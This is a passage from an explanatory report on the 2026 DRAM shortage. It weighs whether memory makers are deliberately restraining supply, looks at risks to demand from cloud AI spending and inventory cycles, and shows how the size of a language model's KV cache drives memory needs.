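TrendForce is independent, but its January forecast for first-quarter prices was far too low. Its 2028 forecast covers a much more distant period and depends on elections, financing and export rules. Its forecast that the shortage will last through 2027 is more reliable, and the dates of the new fabs also support it.

### Whether the makers are holding back

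The technology columnist Tim Culpan has argued that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are raising prices without shipping more memory. The third-quarter figures seem to support him, since the industry's revenue grew by 24.5% while bit shipments grew by only 4%. The makers usually reply that they have no cleanroom space left to produce more.

In a market this tight, the largest makers have the least reason to expand quickly, and they can profit from restraint without any agreement among them. Suppose a 1% increase in the world's DRAM supply lowers prices by 10%, and each maker's share of output matches its share of revenue. If Samsung, with 38% of the market, makes 1% more, world supply rises by 0.38%, prices fall by 3.8%, and Samsung's revenue falls by about 2.8%. The same increase by CXMT, with 9%, would lower prices by only 0.9% and slightly raise its revenue.

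This gives the makers a motive, but there is little sign that they held back production in 2026. To withhold chips, a company has to leave machines idle, as the makers openly did in 2023, or let unsold chips pile up. In 2026, suppliers' stocks were at historic lows and the makers were getting more memory out of their existing fabs.

Han described manufacturers as continuing to restrict shipments, but this probably applied only to customers without priority, so it may not support Culpan. TrendForce expected the industry's total bit shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as suppliers added capacity and moved to newer processes.

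The case that DRAM makers held back is stronger for investment. They cut spending during the slump, which partly explains the shortage of cleanrooms, but their losses at the time explain those cuts better than a plan to create a shortage does.

TechInsights expected the three companies to generate roughly $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, almost eight times the $38 billion investment that SK Hynix's board approved in August. The companies could now afford many more fabs, but a fab started in 2026 would not relieve the shortage before 2028 or 2029.

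A lack of cleanroom space is therefore a better explanation than deliberate restraint for slow growth in 2026. Restraint is a real possibility in 2028, because SK Hynix and Samsung both plan to equip finished cleanrooms only as demand requires. If DRAM prices are still high then while finished cleanrooms stand empty, a lack of space would no longer explain the high prices. Empty cleanrooms would not prove deliberate restraint, though, since a shortage of equipment could also leave them empty.

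### What could reduce demand

The biggest risk is that cloud companies cut their spending on AI. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. DRAM and flash would take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. With total spending in 2025 set at 100, the forecast gives these amounts:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
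|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 100 | 198 | 297 |
| DRAM and flash | – | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | – | 105 | 95 |

Cloud companies would more than double their spending on memory in 2027 while spending 9% less on everything else, including buildings, processors and networks. That is hard to believe, because new memory is of little use without servers to put it in. To avoid cutting other spending, the companies would have to raise their total budgets further, buy less memory or pay lower prices than TrendForce expected in August.

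Raising budgets may be difficult. TrendForce noted in July that some cloud companies already had negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Outlook Respawn reported that Kyung Kye-hyun, a former head of Samsung's chip business, warned that memory demand could weaken after 2028 if large technology companies fail to earn enough from AI. He also cited an estimate that global memory capacity could reach 6 million wafers a month by the second half of 2027. That figure appears to include flash, so it can't be compared with the 2.25 million wafers a month estimated for DRAM in 2025.

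Cloud companies could also reduce their orders without using any less memory. In the second quarter of 2026, a shortage of server CPUs slowed the assembly of new machines, and DRAM piled up at US cloud companies. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* described buyers as aggressively building inventory. If a company uses 100 units a quarter but orders 110 to build up its stock, its orders fall by 9% when it stops stockpiling. If it then orders 90 and takes the other 10 from stock, its orders are 18% below their original level. Such cuts could end a modest shortage within a few quarters, but it could return once the stock ran out.

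Phone and PC makers have already cut back. Gartner expected servers to take 38% of DRAM bits in 2026, leaving 62% for phones, PCs and other products. A 10% fall in demand for those other products would reduce total demand by 6.2%, almost matching the 6.3% undersupply Gartner forecast for the year. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* also found that high costs were forcing buyers to switch to modules with less memory.

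So far, data centres have bought most of the memory that phone and PC makers gave up. If AI demand also weakened, some of these makers would probably buy more again as prices fell. That would slow the fall in prices, though people who have just bought a phone with less memory won't necessarily replace it early.

AI companies could also find ways to use less memory. A language model keeps intermediate results for all the text it is working on, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for each new word. In a common design, the cache needs this much memory:

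bytes = 2 × layers × heads × values per head × bytes per value × tokens

Tokens are words or pieces of words, and heads are parallel parts of each layer. A hypothetical model with 80 layers, 8 heads and 128 values per head, stored at 2 bytes each, needs about 328 kilobytes of memory per token, so a 100,000-token session needs 33 gigabytes. Using one byte per value halves that to 16 gigabytes, and using half a byte reduces it to 8. Engineers can also share stored values between heads or discard the least important ones, although either can make the model less accurate.

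Software changes like these can reach existing servers within weeks, much sooner than a new fab can produce memory. However, AI agents are increasing demand. TrendForce's May forecast described their requests as changing from single questions into continuous cycles, which means longer sessions and larger caches. If memory per session halves but companies run twice as many sessions, they need the same amount of DRAM.

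While memory is short, companies will probably use most of any memory saved by more efficient software to serve more customers, much as data-centre operators have spread scarce DRAM over more servers. The software would reduce orders only if the memory needed per AI session fell faster than the number of sessions grew.
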